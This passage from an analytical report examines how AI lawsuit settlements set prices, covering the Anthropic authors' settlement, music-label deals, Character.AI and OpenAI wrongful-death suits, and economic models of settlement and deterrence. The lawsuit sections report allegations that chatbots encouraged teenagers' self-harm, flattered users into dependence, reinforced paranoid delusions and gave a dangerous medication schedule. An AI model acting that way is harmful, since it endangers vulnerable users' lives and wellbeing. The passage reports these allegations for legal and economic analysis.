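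Luke McDonagh, a law professor at the London School of Economics with no such stake, said in Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) that the total "indicates the kind of level" that could resolve other AI copyright cases, and that it could guide licensing. He added that $3,000 a work was manageable for a company as valuable as Anthropic but could be harder for smaller companies to pay.

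Copyright owners' groups welcomed the deal. Michigan Public (2025) quoted Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild, as expecting more licensing. Keith Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, said the deal proved that AI companies could afford to pay.

Many authors thought the price was too low. About twenty people told the court so, and some cited the $150,000 maximum. Martínez-Olguín answered that they had not weighed the risk of losing, which would have left the class with nothing. Other objectors wanted her to order Anthropic to delete its models, name its sources in Claude's answers or stop training on scanned books, but the settlement could not provide any of these. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, and the court would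 not hear them because the deal didn't affect their rights.

The journalist John Carreyrou and several other writers sued Anthropic and other AI companies. They argued in their complaint that class settlements of this kind let developers end valuable claims for far too little money.

Only 350 class members validly opted out on time, and they owned 1,802 of the books, or 0.4%. As a share of people who received a notice, the opt-out rate was still about seven times the rate in the FTC's study of consumer settlements. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since filed a group of lawsuits. They include the novelist Laura Esquivel, whom the court let opt out late because of a stroke.

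These suits may produce the next public price per book, but it will be hard to compare with the first. If all the opt-outs sued together and their claims had an expected value of $3,000 a book, the total would be $5.4 million. If the case would also cost Anthropic $5 million to defend, the company would pay up to $10.4 million, or about $5,800 a book, to avoid a trial. The opt-outs could therefore get nearly twice the class's price without having stronger claims, because the defense cost is spread over so few books.

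### The price of piracy

Under Alsup's ruling, a company can buy a printed book, scan it and train on it without the author's permission. A developer that can do this lawfully has no reason to pay $3,000 a book for permission. At $20 a copy, all 482,460 books would have cost about $9.6 million, less than 1% of the settlement.

The figure may still matter for past conduct. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, suggests that the settlement could push other developers to settle or buy licences, because many of them may have used the same pirated collections. If so, $3,000 a book could become the usual price for having used pirated books in the early 2020s, which companies don't need to do again.

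A case against Meta suggests that even pirated books have no fixed settlement price. Richard Kadrey and other writers sued Meta in the same federal district for using their books to train its Llama models. Meta, too, had taken books from pirate libraries. In June 2025, the same month as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use because the writers had not produced enough evidence that training on their books had hurt sales. He stressed that this did not mean training was always fair use.

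The authors have since turned to how Meta got the books. It used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a computer downloading a file also sends pieces of it to other users. In March 2026 Chhabria let the authors add a claim that Meta had helped those users infringe, but he refused their request for broader evidence about a possible class action. The magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence later let Meta withhold internal messages about whether the downloading was legal.

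Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, while Meta was still fighting in the summer of 2026 over broadly similar downloads. The strength of the evidence may explain part of the difference, but class certification probably explains more. Judge Alsup certified a class against Anthropic, whereas Meta has so far faced only the named authors' claims, which even at $150,000 a book come to a small sum for a company of its size. If Judge Chhabria had certified a similar class, Meta would have faced a possible loss in the billions, and $3,000 a book would have been an obvious starting point for negotiations.

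The settlement makes that easier because it sets a price per title. Anthropic agreed to pay another $3,000 for each eligible title added to the list, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5bn to settle lawsuit over using pirated books*. Another defendant can multiply $3,000 by the number of registered books in its own files.

### What the later deals paid

The next AI copyright settlements were in music. Universal Music Group settled with Udio, an AI song generator, on 29 October 2025, less than two months after Anthropic's deal became public. Warner Music settled with Udio on 19 November and with Udio's rival Suno about a week later. Fortune's *What Warner Music's settlement with Suno says about the AI bubble* (2025) contrasts the year between Warner's suit against Suno and their settlement with the seven years that the media company Viacom fought YouTube over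 uploaded clips.

The companies did not announce a price for any of these deals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the $3,000 figure influenced them. The terms they announced look quite different from Anthropic's. Universal received a "compensatory legal settlement", according to Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*, but it also licensed its recordings and songs to Udio for a new subscription service. Artists reportedly have to opt in before Udio can use their work. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Warner's deal with Udio also included plans for a joint service using licensed songs.

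A label that expects to earn money from the defendant's future business may accept less for past copying, much as Clearview's claimants accepted a stake in the company. Dividing the cash by the number of songs would then understate what the label received. It would also be hard to know how much of a payment settled the lawsuit and how much bought the licence.

Suno could hardly have paid Anthropic's $1.5 billion total in any case, since that was 61% of the $2.45 billion Suno was worth when it settled with Warner. Labels holding the rights to 482,460 recordings could not have collected $3,000 for each without taking most of the company. AI Law Wiki's *Major Labels Settle Suno Udio 2026* says that settlement talks between Suno and the remaining labels stalled over licensing fees and reported demands for a share of the company.

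The same page reports that Sony, which is still suing, has sought the terms of the Warner–Suno deal through the court process. A wiki is weak evidence of what happened in a lawsuit, but if the report is right, it is a rare direct sign of a litigant seeking an earlier settlement's price to use in its own case. It also suggests that no second figure has appeared because of confidentiality rather than a lack of interest.

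A public licence price for books existed before the settlement. In 2024 HarperCollins asked some of its authors to accept $2,500 a title, half of the $5,000 that an AI company had offered for a three-year licence. Anthropic paid less than the full $5,000, about $3,000 for each pirated book, and got no right to keep using the books. The HarperCollins offer also covered only selected titles by authors who agreed, while the settlement class included everything on the list, from bestsellers to books that hardly anyone buys. Still, an author negotiating a licence would do better to cite HarperCollins's price than Anthropic's.

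Claims over images may not fit the formula. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Fortune that Warner Bros.' suit against Midjourney, which makes an image generator, focuses on how people can use it to produce pictures of superheroes. Anthropic's settlement did not set a price for claims about outputs like these.

### What other claimants copied

Within weeks of the piracy evidence emerging, the music companies already suing Anthropic over song lyrics wanted to add a claim that it had distributed lyrics without a licence, as well as training on them, according to Music Business Worldwide. Their lawyers complained that they had earlier asked Anthropic for this kind of information. The authors suing Meta similarly added a BitTorrent claim. In both cases the claimants had learned which accusation was most likely to succeed, and that raises the value of a claim whether or not anyone mentions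 $3,000.

More copyright owners are also suing. They had filed 60 AI cases in the United States by the end of November 2025, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025*. By the middle of 2026 there were more than 100, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight more in that month alone. The number was rising before Anthropic settled, and AI companies were growing quickly, so the settlement doesn't explain all of the increase. But lawyers can see from a $1.5 billion payment that this kind of case can be worth bringing, as they could from Facebook's settlement under the Illinois privacy law.

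The Copyright Alliance, which represents the people who would be selling the licences, also says that licensing talks have picked up since the settlement. But Universal had been suing Udio since June 2024, so those two companies may have been close to a deal before the settlement.

A ruling on training could soon affect the price more than any of these deals. Copyhype (2026) quotes a November 2026 article in which Coke Morgan Stewart, a former deputy director of the US Patent and Trademark Office, complained that the Justice Department had sided with OpenAI on fair use. If appeal courts agree with the department, developers will owe nothing for training on books they have bought, and $3,000 will apply only to pirated copies. If they decide that training needs permission, every developer will need licences for the books it already uses, and authors will have no reason to treat a settlement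 for past piracy as the most they can ask.

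## What price has been put on deaths, injuries and discrimination linked to AI?

The price per book in Anthropic's settlement was public and easy to multiply by the number of books. The first AI companies to settle claims over the deaths and injuries of their users kept the amounts secret, so there is no public price for a death linked to a chatbot. Copyright law also sets a range of damages for each book, while the value of a death depends on what a jury would award.

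### Five cases against Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them fictional. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google over his death. She alleged that the app had drawn him into a sexualised relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the company had not responded adequately when he wrote about harming himself. Families in other states made similar claims. In one case, a chatbot had allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

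A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies disclosed no terms and the filings contain no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

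Even if the total leaked, it would not show the price of a death, because the five cases also included injuries. It would also be hard to know who paid. In 2024 Google rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. A start-up on its own could have paid only what it could afford, as Purdue and Clearview did, but that limit probably mattered less with Google as a defendant.

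Character.AI announced its biggest known product change in October 2025, before the settlement, when it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. The lawsuits may have prompted the change, but the settlement price can't have influenced it.

### What the Garcia ruling decided

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit, but in May 2025 she let most of it go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow a claim, so Conway did not decide whether the app had contributed to Setzer's death.

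One dispute was whether the app was a product. A company can be liable for a defective product without proof that it was careless, a rule called strict liability, but the rule doesn't cover services. Courts also generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and earlier judges had rejected such claims over video games and Dungeons & Dragons. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Conway's order in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, separates the app's content from its design. Garcia objected to content, namely what the characters wrote about sex and suicide. She also objected to the design, alleging that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users block indecent material and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design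 defects", and allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned those defects.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, as it protects video games. Conway accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. The free-speech group FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis "cursory". Conway did dismiss the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, Futurism reported.

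A ruling like this can raise the settlement price sharply. Suppose a family has a 50% chance of getting past a judge's decision on whether to dismiss the case and, if it does, a 40% chance of winning $10 million at trial. Ignoring legal costs, its claim is worth $2 million before the ruling and $4 million after it. Garcia settled after her ruling. A family suing a different company in another state still has to get past that stage, so its claim is worth less than hers even if the facts are identical.

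The settlement ended the case before a jury could consider whether the app's design had caused the death, and before an appeal court could resolve the questions about products and speech. Those questions might have had to wait until after a trial because, according to FIRE's page, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Conway's order, like Alsup's in the Anthropic case, doesn't bind other judges.

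The order may still have encouraged more suits. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the order would lead lawyers to file more. He added that early wins like this one could turn out to be false hope.

### Can a secret price become a focal price?

For a figure to work as a focal point, both sides have to know it and expect the other to know it too. A defendant and lawyers who have settled with it before can meet that condition even if nobody else knows the amount. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which brought Garcia's case, told a California court in November 2025 that they also represented several families whose claims against Character.AI had not yet been filed. If those claims go ahead, both sides could start from the secret figure.

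The same lawyers are also suing OpenAI, which was not a party to the Character.AI deal and presumably doesn't know the amount paid. If the deal is confidential, as such deals usually are, the lawyers can't tell OpenAI the amount, but they can still use it when advising a client to refuse an offer. A high payment would then raise only the claimant's estimate of what the case is worth, which makes a trial more likely, as in Babcock and Pogarsky's experiment.

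An insurer that covers several AI companies may also use the payment in one case to decide how much to set aside for others, although no public evidence shows that this has happened with chatbots.

Secret settlements put a family at a disadvantage if its lawyer is new to these cases. Suppose a company has secretly settled ten similar claims for $450,000 each and would pay up to $500,000 to avoid another trial. A family that knows about those settlements will probably hold out for something near $450,000. A family that doesn't know about them, and for whom any settlement above $300,000 is better than a trial, might accept $350,000. Secrecy would then save the company about $100,000.

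That family may hear rumours instead, and Depoorter argues that unusually high settlements are the ones lawyers talk about. Confidential payments may also be higher to begin with, because a claimant can charge for keeping quiet. So a rumoured figure is likely to exceed the value of a typical claim, and a family that relies on it may turn down a reasonable offer.

Secret settlement amounts can still come out. Within six weeks of the Garcia settlement, an Orlando law firm asked the court for a share of it as a contingency fee, which depends on how much the client recovers. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that the firm said it had not been told about the deal. A former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless", and the judge ordered the firm to produce documents to support them. A dispute over a percentage can force the parties to tell a judge the total, although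 the judge may keep it sealed. Some states also have laws that limit what the parties to a settlement can keep secret.

### Cars, jobs and housing

Other kinds of automated system have produced public or reported payments, but each measures something different.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a young woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The jury put most of the blame on the driver, but Tesla's share of the award was at least $100 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla challenged the verdict.

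An award like that is a poor measure of the value of a life. Suppose a jury values a death at $10 million, finds the company 30% responsible and adds $20 million to punish it. The company owes $23 million, of which $3 million is compensation for the death. The other $20 million depends on how badly the jury thinks the company behaved, so a company that behaved better might owe less for a similar death.

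Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, reached a private settlement with a pedestrian whom one of its robotaxis dragged along a San Francisco road in October 2023. Another car had hit her and thrown her into its path. News reports put the settlement in the millions of dollars, but Cruise did not announce the amount. Cruise was also under investigation for how it had described the crash to regulators, so it had reasons to settle that had little to do with her injuries.

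The discrimination settlements are much smaller. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that software used by iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, automatically rejected older job applicants. The company settled for a six-figure sum in 2023. SafeRent, whose software scores prospective tenants, settled a class action in 2024 for a few million dollars. Renters who used housing vouchers had alleged that the scores put them at a disadvantage. SafeRent also agreed to change how it scored such applicants, which may have mattered more to them than the money. In both cases, many people shared one modest fund as compensation for a missed chance at a job or a home.

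These payments are also hard to apply to chatbots because the dispute over cause is different. Investigators can reconstruct a car's movements from its data and read a hiring rule in the code. In a suicide case, the jury would have to decide how much a series of conversations contributed to a decision that may have had several causes.

### The cases against OpenAI

In November 2025, the two organisations that had sued Character.AI asked to coordinate eight cases alleging that ChatGPT had killed or injured its users. Coordination is California's version of multidistrict litigation for suits in its own courts. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had fostered dependence through the chatbot's memory of personal details, humanlike manner and tendency to flatter users. They also described chatbot litigation as a new field with few appeal rulings.

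The order in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) granted the request for coordination on 3 February and covered 12 cases, including four that others had filed in the meantime. OpenAI supported the request. Two claimants opposed it, including Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide. The order doesn't give their reasons, but it froze every case until a trial judge was assigned, so a family with an early case faced a delay.

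By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That is nearly three times the number in February. Not all of them concern deaths. Relatives of people who had died brought four of the seven claims whose lawyers asked for coordination, and surviving users brought the other three.

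The newer suits are just as varied. Tech Justice Law (2026), as the project is now called, announced three in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide after conversations about philosophy in which ChatGPT allegedly presented death as freedom. In the other two, adults now recovering say the chatbot caused their psychosis. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say ChatGPT gave their daughter a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

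OpenAI denies that its products were responsible for Adam Raine's death. In the coordinated cases, it argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would rule out strict liability and require the families to prove that the company was careless. Conway largely rejected that argument in Florida, but the California judge, Ethan Schulman, is free to rule differently, and his decision could change the price of all 33 claims.

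Not every case has joined the group. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that his family was plotting against him. His mother's estate sued in state court and his own estate in federal court. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal suit, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He noted that what OpenAI should have warned about depends on which risks it knew of, and that these may differ between violence and self-harm.

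The eight states that joined Florida in suing OpenAI are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their suits, all filed on 14 October, share lawyers and long identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI misled the public about safety, designed the chatbot to build dependence and collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that act on their own.

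The table sets out what a public figure in each group of cases would measure.

| Cases | Court | What a public figure would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 33 coordinated suits by families and users | San Francisco Superior Court | One death or one psychological injury |
| Suit by Soelberg's estate | Federal court in San Francisco | A suicide that followed a killing |
| Florida and eight other states | Nine state courts | Penalties and safety terms for a whole state |
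| Proposed class action for children | Federal court in Northern California | The use of one child's data |

### Which price will become public first?

A state will probably be first to announce a sum that OpenAI has agreed to pay over harm to users, because attorneys general usually publicise their settlements, as they did with Meta. That sum would cover misleading statements to millions of people, so dividing it by the number of deaths would not give a meaningful price per death. The nine suits are in nine courts, and if the states settled separately, there could soon be several different prices per resident.

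The first public price for a death is more likely to come from a California jury than from a settlement, because the families' settlements will probably be as confidential as Character.AI's. The Raine case is an obvious candidate for a test trial, since Edelson, the family's law firm, describes it as the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Edelson also represents dozens of other families suing AI companies and had a role in the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement, so it can afford to turn down an early offer. Its clients allege that shortly before releasing GPT-4o, the model in many of these cases, OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide. A jury that believed this could add punitive damages, and the total would then be a poor guide to cases without such evidence. The suit by Soelberg's estate could reach a jury sooner because it doesn't have to wait for the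 coordinated cases, but few other claims involve a killing.

OpenAI can avoid a verdict in any of these cases by offering the plaintiffs enough to settle. With 33 cases in one court and more arriving, it has a strong reason to pay extra to avoid losing the first, as the drug distributors did in Ohio. As in Che and Yi's model, it is more likely to go to trial in a case it expects to win. The first verdict could therefore come from one of the weaker claims, and a win for OpenAI would lower the price of settling the stronger ones.

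Until there is a verdict, the closest public figure is the $6 million award against Meta and Google in Los Angeles. The claimant survived, so a bereaved family can argue that its claim is worth more. OpenAI can answer that Meta is appealing and that the award concerned social media apps.

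## Does a known settlement price make firms accept more harm?

Once a type of claim has a usual price, a company can multiply that price by the number of claims it expects and compare the result with the cost of preventing them. If the price is too low, the company will prevent less harm than it should. This worry about early settlements is sound in theory, but the evidence from real companies is weaker. Two of the best-known figures that businesses have put on deaths or overdoses had nothing to do with settlement prices, and companies have often changed a product before anyone knew what a claim would cost.

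### How much safety a price buys

Economists assume that a company keeps spending on safety until another dollar would reduce its expected liability by less than a dollar. Expected liability is the chance that a harm leads to a payment, multiplied by the size of the payment. Harm to other people matters in this calculation only if the company has to pay for it.

Suppose a product causes 100 injuries a year, each doing $5 million of harm. One victim in ten makes a claim, and claims usually settle for $2 million. The harm totals $500 million a year, and the company pays out $20 million. Each injury therefore costs the company $200,000 on average, and it will spend up to that much to prevent one.

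A safeguard costing $60 million a year would halve the injuries, or $1.2 million for each one prevented. It would avoid $250 million of harm but save the company only $10 million, so the company doesn't buy it. The company would buy an equally effective safeguard for $8 million. The table shows how the claim rate and the usual settlement would have to change for the company to buy the $60 million safeguard.

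| Victims who claim | Usual settlement | Average cost of an injury to the company | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | $10 million | No |
| 10% | $5 million | $500,000 | $25 million | No |
| 10% | $15 million | $1.5 million | $75 million | Yes |
| 50% | $2 million | $1 million | $50 million | No |
| 70% | $2 million | $1.4 million | $70 million | Yes |
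| 40% | $4 million | $1.6 million | $80 million | Yes |

In the second row, every claimant gets full compensation, but the company still doesn't buy the safeguard because nine in ten victims never make a claim. At that claim rate, each claimant would have to receive $50 million for the company to bear the full cost of the harm. This is the usual argument for multiplying damages.

So far the company has known the price, but before the first settlement it would have had to guess. Suppose it thought that claims were equally likely to cost $2 million or $26 million each. The average is $14 million, so the safeguard would save $70 million and the company would buy it. If the first claim then settled for $2 million and the company expected the rest to follow, it would drop the safeguard, whereas a $26 million settlement would lead it to keep the safeguard. The first settlement can raise or lower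 safety spending, depending on what the company expected beforehand.

Certainty can also reduce care when the price is no lower than the company expected. Suppose the price per claim were equally likely to be $2 million or $20 million, an average of $11 million. The safeguard would save $55 million on average, slightly less than it costs, but a company that couldn't survive paying ten claims at $20 million might buy it anyway. If the company knew that every claim would cost $11 million, it would have no reason to buy the safeguard.

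### Settling can raise or lower deterrence

Settlements seem to weaken deterrence because a company that settles pays less than it would have lost at trial, but Shavell points out that they also lead more victims to sue, which strengthens deterrence. In his model, a company chooses the level of care that minimizes its spending on care plus the chance of an accident multiplied by what an accident would cost it.

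In one of his examples, an accident does $100,000 of harm. The victim has to spend $25,000 on preparation before bargaining or going to court, and a trial would cost her another $30,000 and the company $40,000. She would be certain to win at trial. If every case went to trial, an accident would cost the company $140,000, so it would spend about $2,550 on care and the chance of an accident would be 1.9%. If it could settle for $90,000, it would spend about $2,020 on care and the chance of an accident would be 2.4%.

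If the victim's preparation costs rise to $75,000, she wouldn't sue without the possibility of a settlement, because a trial would bring her only $70,000 after trial costs. The company would then take no care, and the chance of an accident would be 50%. A $90,000 settlement covers her preparation costs, so she sues, and the chance of an accident falls back to 2.4%.

Shavell calculates that the ideal payment is the harm plus the victim's preparation costs, because an accident imposes both on society. In the first version that is $125,000, so the $90,000 settlement is too low. Society still does better with the low settlement than with trials, because care, expected harm and legal costs total about $5,000 with settlements and over $6,200 with trials. At the ideal amount the total is $4,900.

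A very low settlement can remove deterrence altogether. In another version, a trial would cost the victim $99,915, leaving her $85 from a $100,000 award, so she settles for $90. The company then takes no care, which makes an accident certain. If it had expected a trial, it would have taken enough care to cut the chance of an accident to 3.2%.

In the model all victims are alike, so either all of them sue or none do. In practice a lower price would probably discourage some victims from suing but not others, so a low early settlement would do more damage than the lower price alone. In the invented example, if the usual settlement fell from $2 million to $1 million and this cut the claim rate from 10% to 5%, the company's average cost per injury would fall by three-quarters, to $50,000.

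### Is a settlement a price or a punishment?

In his 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions*, the law professor Robert Cooter defined a price as money the law requires people to pay for doing something it permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something it forbids. According to a review in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, a 1985 set of summaries, a price rises gradually, so people weigh it against the benefit and respond when it changes. A sanction begins abruptly at a line. Most people stay clear of the line, so moving it affects them more than a moderate change in the penalty does. A price also depends only on the harm, whereas a sanction usually depends on what the person intended.

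A settlement without an admission of fault looks more like a price, because the company has not accepted that it did anything forbidden and, unless the terms say otherwise, can carry on once it has paid. The amount may not depend on intent, even where damages set by law do. Copyright law sets much higher maximum damages for wilful copying, but Anthropic agreed to pay the same sum for every listed book.

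Cooter advised using prices when officials can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best, and sanctions when they know what people ought to do but can't easily measure the harm. Most of the first AI cases belong in the second group. A court can far more easily tell a developer not to download books from pirate libraries, or not to let a chatbot encourage a teenager's suicide, than it can measure the harm from either.

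For some harms, no amount of money would make the victim whole. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, gives the example of a parent who has lost a child. He proposes that courts in such cases set damages high enough to make a company take the care the community expects. If people expect a company to spend $100 on a precaution that cuts the chance of a child's death by one in 10,000, the damages should be $100 divided by 0.0001, or $1 million. That is the amount that makes the precaution worth its cost to the company, not the value of the child's life. In the invented example, the same method gives $1.2 million per injury. If only one victim in ten claims, the payment per claim would have to be $12 million, six times the usual settlement.

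In *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, Migotti (2024) accepts that it is easy to make some penalties look like prices, but denies that penalties and prices are the same in practice just because both attach a cost to an action.

### The day-care fine

The most cited evidence that people can mistake a penalty for a price comes from a study of parents rather than companies. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and when parents were late a teacher had to wait with the child. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. For comparison, fees were 1,400 shekels a month, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine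 without explanation.

| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. One is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The other is that parents took the fine as a sign that paying 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. The contract had never mentioned lateness, so before the fine, a parent who was late too often might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place.

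The information explanation applies well to new kinds of harm. Before the first settlement, a company doesn't know whether it faces a modest bill, a ban or bankruptcy, and a modest settlement is evidence that it faces only a modest bill. The kindness explanation applies less well, because few companies avoid harming strangers out of kindness.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with data on each family, and lateness rose again. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. In online surveys about the same situation, however, people answered that a fine would make them late less often, and they returned to their earlier answers once it was removed. Lateness also fell in a French city a year after it began fining late parents. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income,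 and the city explained it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The city could also exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think that paying was the worst that could happen.

Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have stopped the lateness. Their result is a warning about small payments that replace a vague but serious threat, and it doesn't show that payments in general encourage harm.

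### Two companies that put a figure on harm

The Ford Pinto was a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. According to the popular story, Ford calculated that paying for the deaths would be cheaper than a repair of about $11 a car. In a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, the law professor Gary Schwartz found most of this story wrong. According to WardsAuto, the memo behind the story was about rollovers in American vehicles generally, not rear-end crashes in Pintos. Ford's staff wrote it for federal regulators, put a dollar value on a life because the regulators did, and did not discuss lawsuits.

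The memo compared the $137 million cost of changing 12.5 million vehicles with $49.5 million of benefits, mostly from avoiding 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each. It counted every death, whether or not anyone sued, which a company looking only at its expected liability would not do. One can still object that $200,000 was far too low for a life.

A better-documented case involves Purdue. In December 2017, the consulting firm McKinsey sent Purdue draft slides on how to keep insurers paying for OxyContin. Insurers and pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers, had grown wary of the drug, according to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *McKinsey Rebates* (2023). One option in the slides was to pay these customers a rebate for each patient newly diagnosed with an overdose or addiction within a month of taking OxyContin. State attorneys general filed the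 slides in court in 2020.

The consultants suggested that Purdue pay between $6,360 and $14,810 for each diagnosis. The lower figure was the cost of a year's supply of the drug, so paying it would in effect have been a refund. The higher figure was an estimate of the extra medical costs in the year around the diagnosis. The consultants forecast 8,306 diagnoses in 2019 among the members of seven large customers, which would have cost Purdue $53 million to $123 million. The pharmacy company CVS accounted for 2,484 of those diagnoses and up to $36.8 million of the cost.

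McKinsey's slides proposed that Purdue pay insurers and benefit managers rebates for OxyContin overdoses, although Deccan Herald's *McKinsey proposed paying pharmacy companies rebates for OxyContin overdoses* describes the recipients as Purdue's distributors. Patients would have received nothing. CVS and the insurer Anthem said they never received such rebates, according to The Hill's *Top consulting firm McKinsey suggested Purdue Pharma give pharmacies rebates*. McKinsey later apologised for its work for Purdue, as Partnership to End Addiction's *McKinsey Apologizes for Its Work With OxyContin Maker Purdue Pharma* reports.

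The rebate proposal to Purdue shows that professional advisers could treat overdoses as a cost to forecast and budget for. The consultants based their figures on drug and medical costs, so the proposal doesn't show the effect of a settlement price. Having to pay a rebate for each overdose would also have given Purdue a small financial reason to prevent overdoses.

Emails in the same court file bear more directly on whether companies treat lawsuits as an ordinary expense. Purdue's 2018 operating budget of $633 million included $83 million for legal fees and $51 million for its medical department. In July 2018, after a former Purdue director was sued, a McKinsey consultant asked a colleague whether the firm should do anything besides "eliminating all our documents and emails". A company can lower its chance of having to pay, and so its expected liability, by destroying evidence as well as by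 preventing harm.

Since the Pinto scandal, companies have also had good reason not to write such calculations down, so a shortage of incriminating memos is weak evidence that no company makes these calculations.

### Other reasons to take care

Companies can lose their reputation as well as the settlement money. Epstein, a law professor, recounts that when Ford was criminally tried over a fatal Pinto crash in Indiana, the publicity was hostile enough for the company to get the trial moved about fifty miles. A jury acquitted Ford in 1980, but the story, most of which was wrong, has hurt its reputation ever since.

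A settlement price is also only a forecast, because any claimant can refuse it. New Mexico refused to settle over the Cambridge Analytica affair and won an award 54 times the combined amount that most of the other states had accepted. Sedgwick's *Four interconnected forces are creating a compressed liability lifecycle* (2026) describes trials becoming rarer even as the risk of one has more influence than ever. Sedgwick sells insurance claims management, so it has an interest in companies worrying about claims. But its account fits the settlement range, in which the amount depends on what each side expects from a trial.

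Courts can also order changes that firms cannot avoid by paying. Meta has to limit teenagers' time on its apps no matter how much it has paid, and Clearview lost nearly all its private customers.

Lawsuits can prompt firms to make changes before any settlement has set a price. Character.AI restricted under-18s' chats before it settled, and OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within weeks of the suit Matthew Raine's family filed in August 2025. Publicity, pressure from legislators and concern for users may also have contributed, but neither company could have been following a known settlement figure.

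Purdue weakens the case for relying on these other pressures, because the convictions and supervision imposed in 2007 did not stop it from breaking the law again almost immediately.

The first settlement can also set the price too high. Suppose the company in the invented example pays its first claimant $6 million, $1 million more than the harm, to avoid the first trial. If all 100 victims each year then claim and get the same amount, the company owes $600 million a year for $500 million of harm. If the product earned $550 million a year before settlements and had no other value, the company would withdraw it, even though it does $50 million more good than harm each year.

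The same price also affects companies differently. A company with only $5 million can't pay ten claims at $2 million each, so it has at most $5 million to lose and won't buy even the $8 million safeguard. A large rival that can pay the full $20 million will buy it. A high price can also drive small companies out of a market and leave it to those that can afford to pay.

### What accounts and insurance policies could reveal

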